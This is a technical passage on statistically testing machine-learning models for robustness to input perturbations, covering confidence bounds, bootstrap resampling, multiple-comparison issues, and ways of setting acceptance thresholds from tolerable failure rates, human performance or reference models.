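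The formula is a large-sample approximation, and its accuracy depends on the number of errors rather than the number of inputs. In an artificial trial in the SAS guide, 35 of 46 patients respond to a drug and 26 to a placebo. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.81 for a two-sided 95% interval, while a more accurate score method gives 1.86. *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data* (Bonett and Price, 2006) proposes two methods that are easy to compute and do at least as well as an established score method. A team with only a few dozen errors should use a method of this kind, because the simple formula can set the upper limit too low.

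### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The tester draws 10,000 photographs at random from the 10,000 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps each photograph's clean and noisy results together and calculates the ratio for the sample. After repeating the draw and calculation several thousand times, the tester takes the value that 95% of the ratios fall below as the upper bound. This method also works for mean squared errors, averages over severities and other measures that have no convenient formula.

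Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of small counts. If the classifier made only three mistakes on the clean inputs, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of them, and the ratio of perturbed to clean error would be undefined in those resamples.

Windmann and colleagues calculate bootstrap intervals for the leading forecasters in SensorFault-Bench. GRU's worst-case ratio on the wind-turbine data is 1.064 (95% interval 1.056 to 1.072), and Chronos-2's on the air-quality data is 1.230 (1.190 to 1.296). They describe the intervals as conditional on the windows and fault draws in the test. When they redrew both with four other random seeds, the worst-case ratios on the air-quality data changed by 0.037 on average and by up to 0.106.

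The redrawn samples all come from the same short record. The air-quality test period covers about 4,800 hourly readings, or 200 days, from which the benchmark draws 10,000 windows of 96 hours. Many windows appear more than once, and neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings. The intervals are suitable for comparing forecasters on this record, but they are probably too narrow to support a claim about performance on next year's data. To support that claim, a developer should resample whole weeks or months instead of single windows.

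### What counts as one test case

The same mistake is easy to make with noise. A tester who applies ten noise patterns to each of 1,000 photographs gets 10,000 results, but these provide much less information than results from 10,000 different photographs, because a sign that is hard to read under one pattern is usually hard to read under the others.

With m noise patterns per photograph and a correlation of r between results on the same photograph, the results are worth this many independent ones:

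effective number = (photographs × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.6, the 10,000 results give about as much precision as 1,560 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of noise patterns would raise this only to 1,667, because the test still includes just 1,000 photographs.

Repeated noise draws are still useful for finding photographs that fail only occasionally. The tester should average the results for each photograph and treat that average as one observation, or bootstrap by resampling whole photographs, each with all its noise patterns. If several photographs show the same physical sign, it is better to group the results by sign than by photograph.

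### Variation between training runs

A confidence bound from a test applies only to the model that the team tested. Retraining gives a different model, and its ratio can be very different, as when PatchTST's jumped from 1.38 to 3.46. TSMixer varied less on the wind-turbine data, where Windmann and colleagues obtained worst-case ratios of 1.26, 1.13 and 1.47 from three runs. Judged on these estimates alone, without confidence bounds, two of the models would meet a threshold of 1.3 and the third would not. Bootstrapping the test data can't measure this variation, because every resample uses the same trained model. ISO's draft describes a different bootstrap, which does measure it because developers resample the dataset and retrain the model each time.

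A team that intends to release one particular model can test that model alone. But if it wants to claim that its training procedure reliably produces acceptable models, each training run counts as one observation. Three passes out of three are weak evidence, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of failing runs is 63%. To get the bound below 10%, the team would need 29 passes in a row.

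Choosing the run with the lowest estimated ratio creates a separate bias, because that estimate tends to be too low. Suppose eight runs all have a true ratio of 1.30 and the team tests each on a separate set of 10,000 photographs. The lowest of the eight estimates will be about 1.21 on average. The team should test the chosen run again on new photographs and use only that result.

### Many families at once

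An acceptance test usually covers several perturbation families. If a model must meet the threshold in every family, the test doesn't need the stricter confidence level that statisticians often use when they run many tests. A model that should fail exceeds the threshold in at least one family. It has at most a 5% chance of passing in that family, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

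Requiring a model to pass in every family makes good models fail more often. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing in each of eight families and the results are independent, it passes all eight only 17% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the road-sign team would need about 62,000 photographs instead of 30,000.

Suppose a supplier tests eight families and makes a separate claim about each one that passes. If the true ratio is exactly at the threshold in all eight, and the results are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of families, so each bound has a confidence level of 99.4% instead of 95%. For the road-sign classifier, this raises the bound from 1.42 to 1.48.

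*Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* points out that Bonferroni intervals can be computed without knowing how the estimates are correlated, but are unnecessarily wide when there are many of them. Narrower alternatives exist. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Simultaneous confidence interval construction for many-to-one of proportion ratios*, compare three adjustments for several ratios with a common baseline, though their formulas are for medical data on paired organs such as eyes. For a perturbation test, the simplest alternative is a bootstrap that resamples each photograph together with all its perturbed versions, which preserves the correlations.

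Reporting only the worst family, as the maximum in SensorFault-Bench does, biases the result upward because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If eight families all have a true ratio of 1.30, and their estimates vary independently with the standard error calculated above, the highest will be about 1.40 on average, or about 1.64 with 1,000 photographs. Using the same clean photographs for every family makes the estimates positively correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

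This bias makes models look worse than they are, so it doesn't make an acceptance test more likely to pass a model that should fail. But it makes comparisons unfair when the models' test sets differ in size, and it makes the identity of the worst family unreliable. When Windmann and colleagues redrew the air-quality test, the worst fault changed for up to three of the seven forecasters. A tester can get a valid bound on the true maximum by calculating the 95% upper bound for each family and taking the highest, which may not belong to the family with the highest estimate.

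### Rare failures

Some applications can tolerate at most one failure per million inputs, and an ordinary test set is far too small to show that a system meets this limit. If N independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/N. Showing that the probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

Simulation can help when a computer can generate the perturbation. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate the violation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn input breaks a stated requirement. For a single photograph, this could be the chance that random noise makes the classifier mislabel it. They argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that this probability is below a threshold,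 without proving that it is zero.

Plain sampling is too slow for estimating very small failure probabilities. If the true probability is one in a million, getting a standard error of 10% of that value takes about 100 million noise patterns. Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The method requires a measure s of how close the classifier is to failing. They define s as the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the original label, so the classifier fails when s reaches 0.

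1. Draw N noisy versions of the photograph and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them reach, for instance the top 10%.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Change each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new copies until the level reaches 0.
6. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

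If each of five rounds keeps 10% of the copies, and 40% of the copies fail in the last round, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. If failure is impossible, the level never reaches 0, so the user also sets a minimum probability, and the method stops and returns zero once the running product falls below it.

That zero means only that the estimate would have been below the minimum, and it isn't a confidence bound on the true probability. The method finds failures by moving gradually towards them, so it could miss a small region of failures surrounded by inputs on which the classifier looks safe. Repeating the simulation shows how much the estimate varies, but every run could miss the same region.

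ISO's draft includes this approach as "statistical reliability engineering". Assessors set a critical probability beforehand, and the system counts as robust if the violation probability is lower. ISO warns that such methods, unlike some formal ones, aren't sound, meaning they don't provide a guarantee. As with the ratio, it is safer to compare the critical probability with an upper bound on the violation probability than with the estimate. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) seeks an upper bound on the probability that random noise causes a misclassification, given a small permissible level.

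A low probability for one photograph is little evidence of a low probability for the next. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines local estimates of this kind with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The result is an estimate, or a confidence bound, for the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. This result depends on the profile. If the model makes more errors at dusk, a team that underestimates how often its cars drive then will get too low a figure.

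### A black-box bound on squared error

For models that predict quantities, a recent method gives a bound on the error itself. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, take a trained network and a fixed dataset and add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times that of each input feature. They then look for the smallest value θ that the mean squared error (MSE) stays within with high probability:

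P(MSE under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

The method uses α = 0.05 and estimates θ by simulation. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any model that always gives the same output for the same input. For classifiers, it replaces the MSE with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

The 95% refers to noise draws on one fixed dataset, whereas the bound of 1.42 for the road-sign classifier allows for the choice of photographs. On a large dataset, the noise mostly averages out, so θ will be close to the average error under noise even if the dataset is unrepresentative. Two of the five datasets have only 31 entries each, and Levene and Harris test the networks for those two on their training data. A developer who uses θ in an acceptance test should resample the inputs as well as the noise.

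The simulation also has sampling error, which a tester can allow for by applying fresh noise to the whole dataset 59 times and taking the largest of the 59 errors. The probability that this error is at or above the true 95th percentile is just over 95%.

Levene and Harris also divide θ by the clean error, which gives a degradation ratio with an upper bound in the numerator. They plot this ratio against σ and call the result a robustness curve. To compare datasets, they fit a smooth S-shaped curve to each plot and calculate a robustness index from it. The table shows the results with noise on every numerical input.

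| Dataset | σ at which θ reaches twice the clean error | Robustness index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Not reached by σ = 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The index ranks cancer deaths as the most robust case, although their error doubles at a lower noise level than in any other case. On the fitted curve at σ = 1, θ is more than 90 times the clean error for cancer deaths but less than twice the clean error for heart disease. Levene and Harris rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes the size of the degradation and leaves only the shape of the curve, so an acceptance test should use θ itself.

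They suggest setting the limit at twice the clean error for the two datasets with numerical targets, and at the "knee" of the curve, where it bends most sharply, for the three classification datasets. A team can set the doubling rule before the test but can find the knee only from the results. For the breast cancer dataset, with noise on every input, the knee is at σ = 0, which would allow no noise. A limit from outside the test can also be uncertain. If it is based on people's performance, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, it has a sampling error that the comparison should include.

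## Deriving the threshold from a tolerable failure rate

ISO's draft requires developers to write down their reason for choosing a limit on the degradation ratio, such as 1.25 or 1.4. A good starting point is the failure rate that the application can tolerate. If a team knows that rate and how often perturbations will affect the inputs, it can calculate the largest acceptable ratio.

Let p0 be the clean error, R the degradation ratio and q the share of inputs in use that arrive perturbed. The overall error is a weighted average of the clean and perturbed errors:

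overall error = (1 − q) × p0 + q × R × p0

If the overall error may be at most p_max, solving for R gives:

largest acceptable R = (p_max / p0 − (1 − q)) / q

The road-sign classifier has a clean error of 2%. Suppose the car can tolerate an overall error of 2.15%.

| Share of signs perturbed (q) | Largest acceptable ratio | Largest acceptable perturbed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 17% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 5% |
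| 25% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 1.075 | 2.15% |

The safety target is the same in every row, but the acceptable increase in error ranges from 7.5% to 750% depending on exposure. A threshold therefore can't be judged too strict or too lax without a figure for exposure. A rule of "at most 10% more errors" would be right for this classifier if three-quarters of the signs it classifies were perturbed, but fifteen times too strict if only 5% were.

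The largest acceptable ratio also depends on the clean error. If retraining lowers the clean error to 1%, that ratio rises from 1.3 to 5.6 at 25% exposure. If the clean error is above 2.15%, the formula gives a ratio below 1, so the model would have to do better on perturbed inputs than on clean ones. The target limits the perturbed error rather than the ratio, so it can be used to set the cap on perturbed error in a rule that limits both.

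The team also needs an upper confidence bound on the weighted error. At 5% exposure and with 10,000 photographs, the classifier's estimated overall error is 2.03% and the 95% bound is 2.26%. The team would need about 83,000 photographs to have an 80% chance of getting the bound below 2.15%.

### From failures per hour to errors per input

Safety engineers usually state targets per hour, per mile or per flight, but tests measure errors per input. To convert between them, a team has to know how often the system needs a correct answer. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) gives a rough example of a model that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. The model fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour.

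For the same reason, q has to be a share of inputs, not of time. A car that spends 5% of its hours in fog may pass fewer than 5% of its signs there, because it drives more slowly.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) makes this conversion part of a wider process. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole system and work out what the machine-learning component must do to control them, in terms that don't depend on any particular technology. They then translate those demands into measurable requirements for the model, which must cover both performance and robustness. Finally, they check the translation through expert review or simulation. AMLAS doesn't supply the tolerable risk, so developers have to get it from an existing system, a standard or the judgement of experts and users.

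*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on AMLAS, applies the process to stop-sign detection. It divides the number of stop signs a car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles by the number the car is expected to encounter over that distance, which gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the frame rate and the car's decision rule determine how many frames must contain a detection. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how far away detection has to begin.

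The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Another requirement keeps false detections below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues don't give the figures that lead to 95%, so the example shows how to derive a threshold but doesn't justify the 95% figure.

They then replace these requirements, and another on the sign's position, with a single requirement that the model's mean average precision be at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so good performance on one can offset poor performance on another. The team therefore has to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets each original requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria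 but still behave in unintended ways.

### Several conditions, weighted by likelihood and harm

A single value of q is too crude for a car that meets noise, rain and fog. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, borrow a definition of risk from decision theory, the average loss over all inputs and perturbations, each counted as often as it occurs. In practice, they estimate the average loss separately in each scenario and add the results, using weights that sum to 1. If qᵢ is the share of inputs in condition i, Eᵢ the error there and hᵢ the average harm per error, this becomes:

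expected harm per input = Σᵢ qᵢ × hᵢ × Eᵢ

Suppose 85% of the road signs to be classified appear in clear conditions, 10% in dusk noise and 5% in fog, and every error does the same harm. Errors in clear conditions and dusk account for 0.85 × 2% + 0.10 × 2.6% = 1.96 of the 2.15 percentage points allowed. This leaves 0.19 points for fog, so the error rate in fog can be at most 0.19 / 0.05 = 3.8%, which is 1.9 times the rate in clear conditions.

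If an error in fog does twice as much harm because other drivers have less time to react, the limit for fog falls to 1.9%. The classifier would then have to be more accurate in fog than in clear air, so the team would probably have to reduce the classifier's errors elsewhere or stop the car from relying on it in fog.

Harm also varies between errors in the same condition. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian matters less if the area around the pedestrian isn't drivable. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about speed limits. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70. Some errors, such as confusing two parking signs, may do no harm at all. A plain degradation ratio can therefore miss a dangerous change, because it stays at 1 if noise removes 60 harmless confusions and adds 60 dangerous ones.

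Schwerdtner and colleagues demonstrated their method on 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They rotated the images, changed their brightness and contrast, added shadows, rain, fog and three kinds of noise, and ran three adversarial attacks. But they counted every changed label as equally harmful and took a plain average over the perturbations, so the scores don't reflect how likely each perturbation is or how harmful each error would be. They acknowledge that someone must still create meaningful loss functions and data distributions for real applications.

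One of their results shows why the weights matter. A different training loss made the classifiers much more robust to adversarial perturbations but hardly changed their robustness to anything else. The size of the overall improvement therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to attacks. Fixed weights suit weather better than attackers, who may attack more often once they find something that works. The method stores the loss for every combination of image and perturbation, so a team can recalculate the risk with other weights, such as those for a foggier city, without running the model again.

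### What the average hides

At 1% exposure, the road-sign classifier may get 17% of perturbed signs wrong and still meet its overall target. That might be acceptable for brief glare, which affects only an occasional sign, but fog can last for hours. On a foggy drive past 40 signs, the classifier would make about seven mistakes instead of the usual one, and the same would happen in every other car in the area that uses it. The classifier could still meet its target averaged over the year, even though people on the road that day faced a much higher risk.

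A team therefore needs to cap the error in each condition as well as the weighted total. It can set each condition's cap at the error that would be tolerable if a whole journey took place in that condition.

Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector is a strict version of this. The detector must reach the same mean average precision of 0.90 throughout the stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and also when signs are up to 50% obscured or severely damaged. This needs no estimate of exposure, because good results in clear weather can't compensate for bad ones in fog, but it holds a rare condition to the same standard as a common one. It also doesn't limit degradation itself, so a detector may fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and pass, while one that starts at 0.91 has almost no room to get worse.

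The average can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because later stages of the system may catch its errors. Hawkins and colleagues allow a weaker requirement for the model if a conventional component provides redundancy or a person can step in, though they note that people tend to trust automation too much. A backup helps most when it doesn't fail under the same conditions as the model. For example, a second camera behind the same dirty windscreen adds very little, while a digital map of stop signs works as well in fog as in clear weather.

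### From an aircraft hazard to a limit per image

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) traces a safety target from an aircraft to a neural network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The network decides whether each camera image contains the sign.

1. Losing the warning, or getting a wrong one, counts as a minor hazard because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Aviation guidance allows a hazard of this severity at most once per 1,000 flight hours.
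2. A fault tree, which shows how failures of individual parts combine, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to signs that the machine-learning component misses. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, assuming two signs on an average four-hour flight.
3. The component looks at 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
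4. If misses in different images are independent and each has probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin and calculates that a test needs at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the error to within half that margin. Under other confirmation rules, the limit would range from roughly 0.09 if the component needs seven detections to 0.18 if it needs five.

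A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten is therefore acceptable in a system that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. But the same formula shows that the confirmation rule also magnifies degradation.

| Probability of a miss per image | Probability of missing the sign altogether |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0039 |

If a perturbation doubles the network's misses, a degradation ratio of 2, the system fails about 78 times as often. The system can therefore tolerate this perturbation on only about 4% of approaches to a sign. Averaging the misses per image would put the limit at 24%, because 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.124, but at that exposure the system would miss nearly five times as many signs as the target allows. Where later stages combine several outputs, a team should apply the exposure formula to the system's failures rather than the model's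 errors.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are correlated, but uses the binomial model only to define the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. That verification has to include the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because meeting the limit per image doesn't guarantee it. In the extreme case where the network misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none, a miss probability of 0.1 per image makes the system fail 500 times as often as the target allows. Lasting perturbations such as fog or a dirty lens bring the system closer to that extreme.

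The example also assumes that the camera works properly and ignores false alarms, which makes the requirements too lenient. The limit of 0.124 covers every miss, whatever its cause. Pai proposes dividing this limit into a share for failures due to a lack of robustness and a share for the rest, but leaves the method for future work, so Pai's example doesn't yet give a threshold for a perturbation test. The road-sign example makes a simple split of this kind, with 2 percentage points for errors that occur even on clean inputs and 0.15 for the extra errors that perturbations cause.

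### Weighting each region of the input space

The operational profile that Dong and colleagues combine with local failure estimates is much finer than clear, dusk and fog. They split the input space into small cells and weight the misclassification probability λᵢ in each cell by the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls there:

probability of misclassification = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

They use the smallest distance between classes to limit each cell's radius, much as Siedel and colleagues set their noise level, so that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. They estimate Opᵢ from the density of the collected data around the cell, and λᵢ by running the model on random points inside it.

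A demonstration with points on a square used 62,500 cells. The plain average of the misclassification probabilities was 0.30%, but the average weighted by how often inputs fell in each cell was 0.49%, because many inputs fell near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its mistakes. Using the plain average would have underestimated the failure rate by more than a third.

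Photographs have far too many possible cells for this, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to eight or 16 numbers, estimate the density in that compressed form, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes, and to a real wheeled robot that detects traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. On the robot, it reduced the mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

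For the underwater vehicle, they also traced misclassifications through a fault tree to hazards such as coming too close to the equipment. They adjust the components' failure probabilities until the risk of the hazard is tolerable. They didn't arrive at a numerical target. They suggest basing one on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found that the records may not exist.

The method handles small perturbations better than large ones. It assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, which may be reasonable for slight sensor noise. Fog usually changes an image enough to move it to a different cell, so the method accounts for fog only if the collected data include enough foggy images. Training data are often a poor guide to how common such images are in real use, because developers tend to balance the data across categories. Dong and colleagues point out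 that the data for estimating exposure don't need labels, so a team can take them from ordinary operation or from earlier products.

### When exposure and harm are poorly known

The main objection to deriving a threshold this way is that few teams know the numbers it requires. Delseny and colleagues list three difficulties: identifying every event that matters, estimating how likely each one is, and estimating the harm it would do. A threshold based on a guessed exposure is also a guess, even if the formula makes it look precise. A developer who wants a model to pass can also raise the threshold by assuming a low exposure, as easily as by choosing a high threshold directly.

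But a team doesn't need an exact figure if it can defend an upper bound. If noise affects somewhere between 5% and 25% of signs, the team can assume 25% and set the limit at 1.3. Safety engineers often build in pessimism of this kind, according to Delseny and colleagues. The team can also turn the formula round and calculate the exposure at which the model would just meet the target:

largest acceptable q = (p_max / p0 − 1) / (R − 1)

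The maximum exposure is 25% for a ratio of 1.3 and 15% for a ratio of 1.5. The team then only has to show that the real exposure is lower, and camera logs and weather records may be enough to do that.

Sensitivity analysis shows which estimates deserve the most work. In the earlier example, the largest acceptable error in fog was 3.8%. If the share of signs in fog doubles to 10%, and the share in clear conditions shrinks to match, the limit falls to 2.9%. If the harm per error doubles instead, it falls to 1.9%. The team should therefore find out more about the consequences of errors in fog before it refines its weather statistics. When several shares are uncertain, it should look for the worst combination that still adds up to 100%, because setting every share to its maximum would count some of the driving twice.

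Overestimating exposure can make the limit impossible to meet, so it is worth measuring exposure once the system is in use and recalculating the limit. A team that can't justify any upper bound on exposure can set q to 1. The perturbed error in every condition must then stay below p_max, the same approach as requiring the stop-sign detector to reach 0.90 in all weather.

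## Setting the threshold by human performance, a reference model or convention

Some teams can't say what failure rate their application tolerates, or can't put an upper bound on how often perturbations occur. They can still justify a threshold by pointing to something people already accept, such as human performance, an earlier model or a customary percentage.

### The point where people start to fail

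Hu and colleagues hold that a model should withstand any change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions. They chose eight image transformations with the help of a hazard checklist. To find out which changes affect people's decisions, they tested about 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

1. For each transformation, they took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, some showing cars and some not, and altered them by random amounts.
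2. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and had to choose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
3. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change, which runs from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, and fitted a smooth curve to people's accuracy.
4. They used a one-sided binomial test to find the visual change at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The range up to that point is the human-tolerated range.

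In one of their examples, frost added to a photograph is barely noticeable at a visual change of 0.005. The photograph is still readable at 0.71, but people can't recognise it at 0.96. They estimated one limit for accuracy and another for consistency, meaning how often the answer for the altered image matched the answer for the original.

| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
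|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Visual change is an imperfect measure of difficulty. People coped with almost twice as much of it from noise as from colour jitter, so each transformation needs its own experiment. The limits also depend on the photographs. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the limit for accuracy was 0.60 for JPEG compression and 0.61 for frost. Within ImageNet, random subsets containing 60% of the images gave similar curves. A team could therefore reuse the limits for similar photographs, but not for a camera with a much lower resolution.

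### A rule with no margin

Within the tolerated range, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. People therefore determine the range of perturbations, and the threshold is an absolute increase in error of zero. Like any limit on degradation alone, this lets a model with poor clean accuracy pass, even if people are much more accurate. A similar requirement applies to consistency.

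Hu and colleagues want 95% confidence that accuracy hasn't dropped. With D for the estimated drop and σ for its standard error, a model passes if:

D + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, so D is 0.0045. With their σ of 0.0061, the left side is 0.0145 and the model fails.

Suppose a model's true drop is exactly zero. It passes only if its estimated drop is at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, which happens 5% of the time. A larger test doesn't help, because it shrinks σ without changing the 5%. The rule is practically impossible for ResNet-50 to meet. With σ at 0.0061, the network would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, and it has only 0.47 points left to gain.

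The rule is even stricter than this calculation suggests. Hu and colleagues calculated σ from the spread between 200 batches of 50 images, but an average over 200 batches varies far less than a single batch. If the batches are independent, the standard error of that average is about 0.0004.

None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. These models dated from 2021 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A rule based on the estimates alone, without requiring 95% confidence, would also have rejected the tested models, because every drop in accuracy they reported was above zero, from 0.11 to 8.0 percentage points.

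The remedy is to allow a margin above zero. A model with no true drop passes 80% of the time if the margin is about 2.5 standard errors, which is 1.5 percentage points for a standard error of 0.0061 and 0.1 points for 0.0004. But the team should first choose the margin by what the application can tolerate, then make the test large enough for it. On a task this easy, a small margin can allow a large relative increase in errors. With a margin of one point and a standard error of 0.0004, ResNet-50 would pass comfortably, although noise nearly doubled its error rate from 0.47% to 0.92%.

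The burden of proof is also reversed between people and models. The tolerated range extends until the test detects that people have got worse, whereas the model passes only if there is evidence that it hasn't. Suppose people are right 95% of the time and an interval of visual change contains 250 answers. Ignoring the smoothing, their accuracy could then fall by about two percentage points before the binomial test detected it. Testing fewer people would widen the tolerated range and make the requirement on the model harder to meet, so the strictness of the safety standard would depend partly on how many people the team could afford to test. A team could avoid this by giving people the same margin as the model.

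### Extending the rule to object detection

An object detector has to find each object as well as name it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split the task accordingly, using the fact that the precision of the whole is a product:

detection precision = localisation precision × precision of classifying the localised objects

They run separate timed experiments with people for the two subtasks and set a requirement for each. A detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task, but one that meets the whole-task requirement may still fail a subtask. If a perturbation raises localisation precision from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers classification precision from 0.90 to 0.85, their product still rises from 0.72 to 0.765, so the drop in classification precision is not visible in the overall score.

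Human limits are harder to set here because precision (how many reported objects are real) trades off against recall (how many real objects the detector reports). The project's page *Reliability Requirements* describes one binomial test for precision and another for recall, both at the point on the precision-recall curve with the most human data. The smaller of the two tolerated ranges becomes the limit.

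Splitting the task can also reveal differences between models. Two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39 for finding people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the requirements, one scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The method works only for tasks and metrics that can be split this way. Reusing the human data for localisation and classification in instance segmentation, where the model also outlines each object, can cut the experiment time by a third.

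### Is human tolerance the right standard?

The case for setting the threshold by human performance is strongest where software takes over a job that people do by sight. If people can still see a car through frost, the information is in the image, and a developer can't excuse the software's failure by saying the task was impossible. Drivers and regulators can also understand this standard without statistics.

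The 200-millisecond viewing time is harder to defend, because a driver usually has longer than that to read a road sign. With more time, people would probably tolerate stronger perturbations, so the published ranges likely understate what a driver can do. The short viewing time does allow a fairer comparison with a neural network, which processes an image in one pass, whereas people given more time can reconsider what they saw. For a safety requirement, though, the viewing time should match what people would have when doing the task.

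Human tolerance is a poor basis for setting thresholds on tasks that people do badly or cannot do at all. Nobody can estimate oxygen pressure by looking at a fluorescence signal, so human performance cannot provide a limit for the oxygen sensor tested by Arcaini and colleagues. Where people can do the task but struggle, as in spotting pedestrians on an unlit road, a limit based on their failures could allow the system to fail in the conditions where it is most needed.

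Models also fail differently from people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the Toronto group's larger follow-up, used 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 object categories. Gaussian and uniform noise affected people similarly, but most networks were more robust to uniform noise. A team that tested only the kind of noise its participants found representative could therefore miss a weakness that people don't share.

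Shen and colleagues compare the model with people directly at every level of visual change, so a model may get worse where people do. Their main score is:

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people's accuracy curve lies above the model's) / (area under people's curve)

A score of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of visual change. ResNet-50 scored 0.635 under median blur, and retraining it on about 12,000 altered images raised the score to 0.828. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, but under Gaussian noise three of the 21 networks were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85.

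Matching human accuracy is a better acceptance test than zero degradation, but equal accuracy doesn't mean equal safety. A driver who can't read a sign usually knows it and can slow down, while a classifier may return a wrong label with high confidence. Human tolerance is therefore more useful for deciding how severe the test should be than how many errors to accept.

### No worse than a model already in use

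A team with an accepted system can require the new model to be no worse than the old one by more than a stated amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. With δ for the margin, and both models tested on the same perturbed inputs, the new model passes if:

upper confidence bound on (new error − old error) < δ

Suppose the road-sign team sets δ at 0.3 percentage points and runs both versions on 10,000 noisy photographs. The new version corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 70 new ones, so its error is 0.1 points higher. The upper bound on the increase is 0.29 points, which is below δ, so the new version passes.

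The reference can also be the same model under better conditions. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a non-inferiority test to compare a classifier's estimated accuracy on new data with its estimated accuracy on the original test data. Every threshold on the absolute increase in error can be seen as a non-inferiority margin, with the model's performance on clean inputs as the reference.

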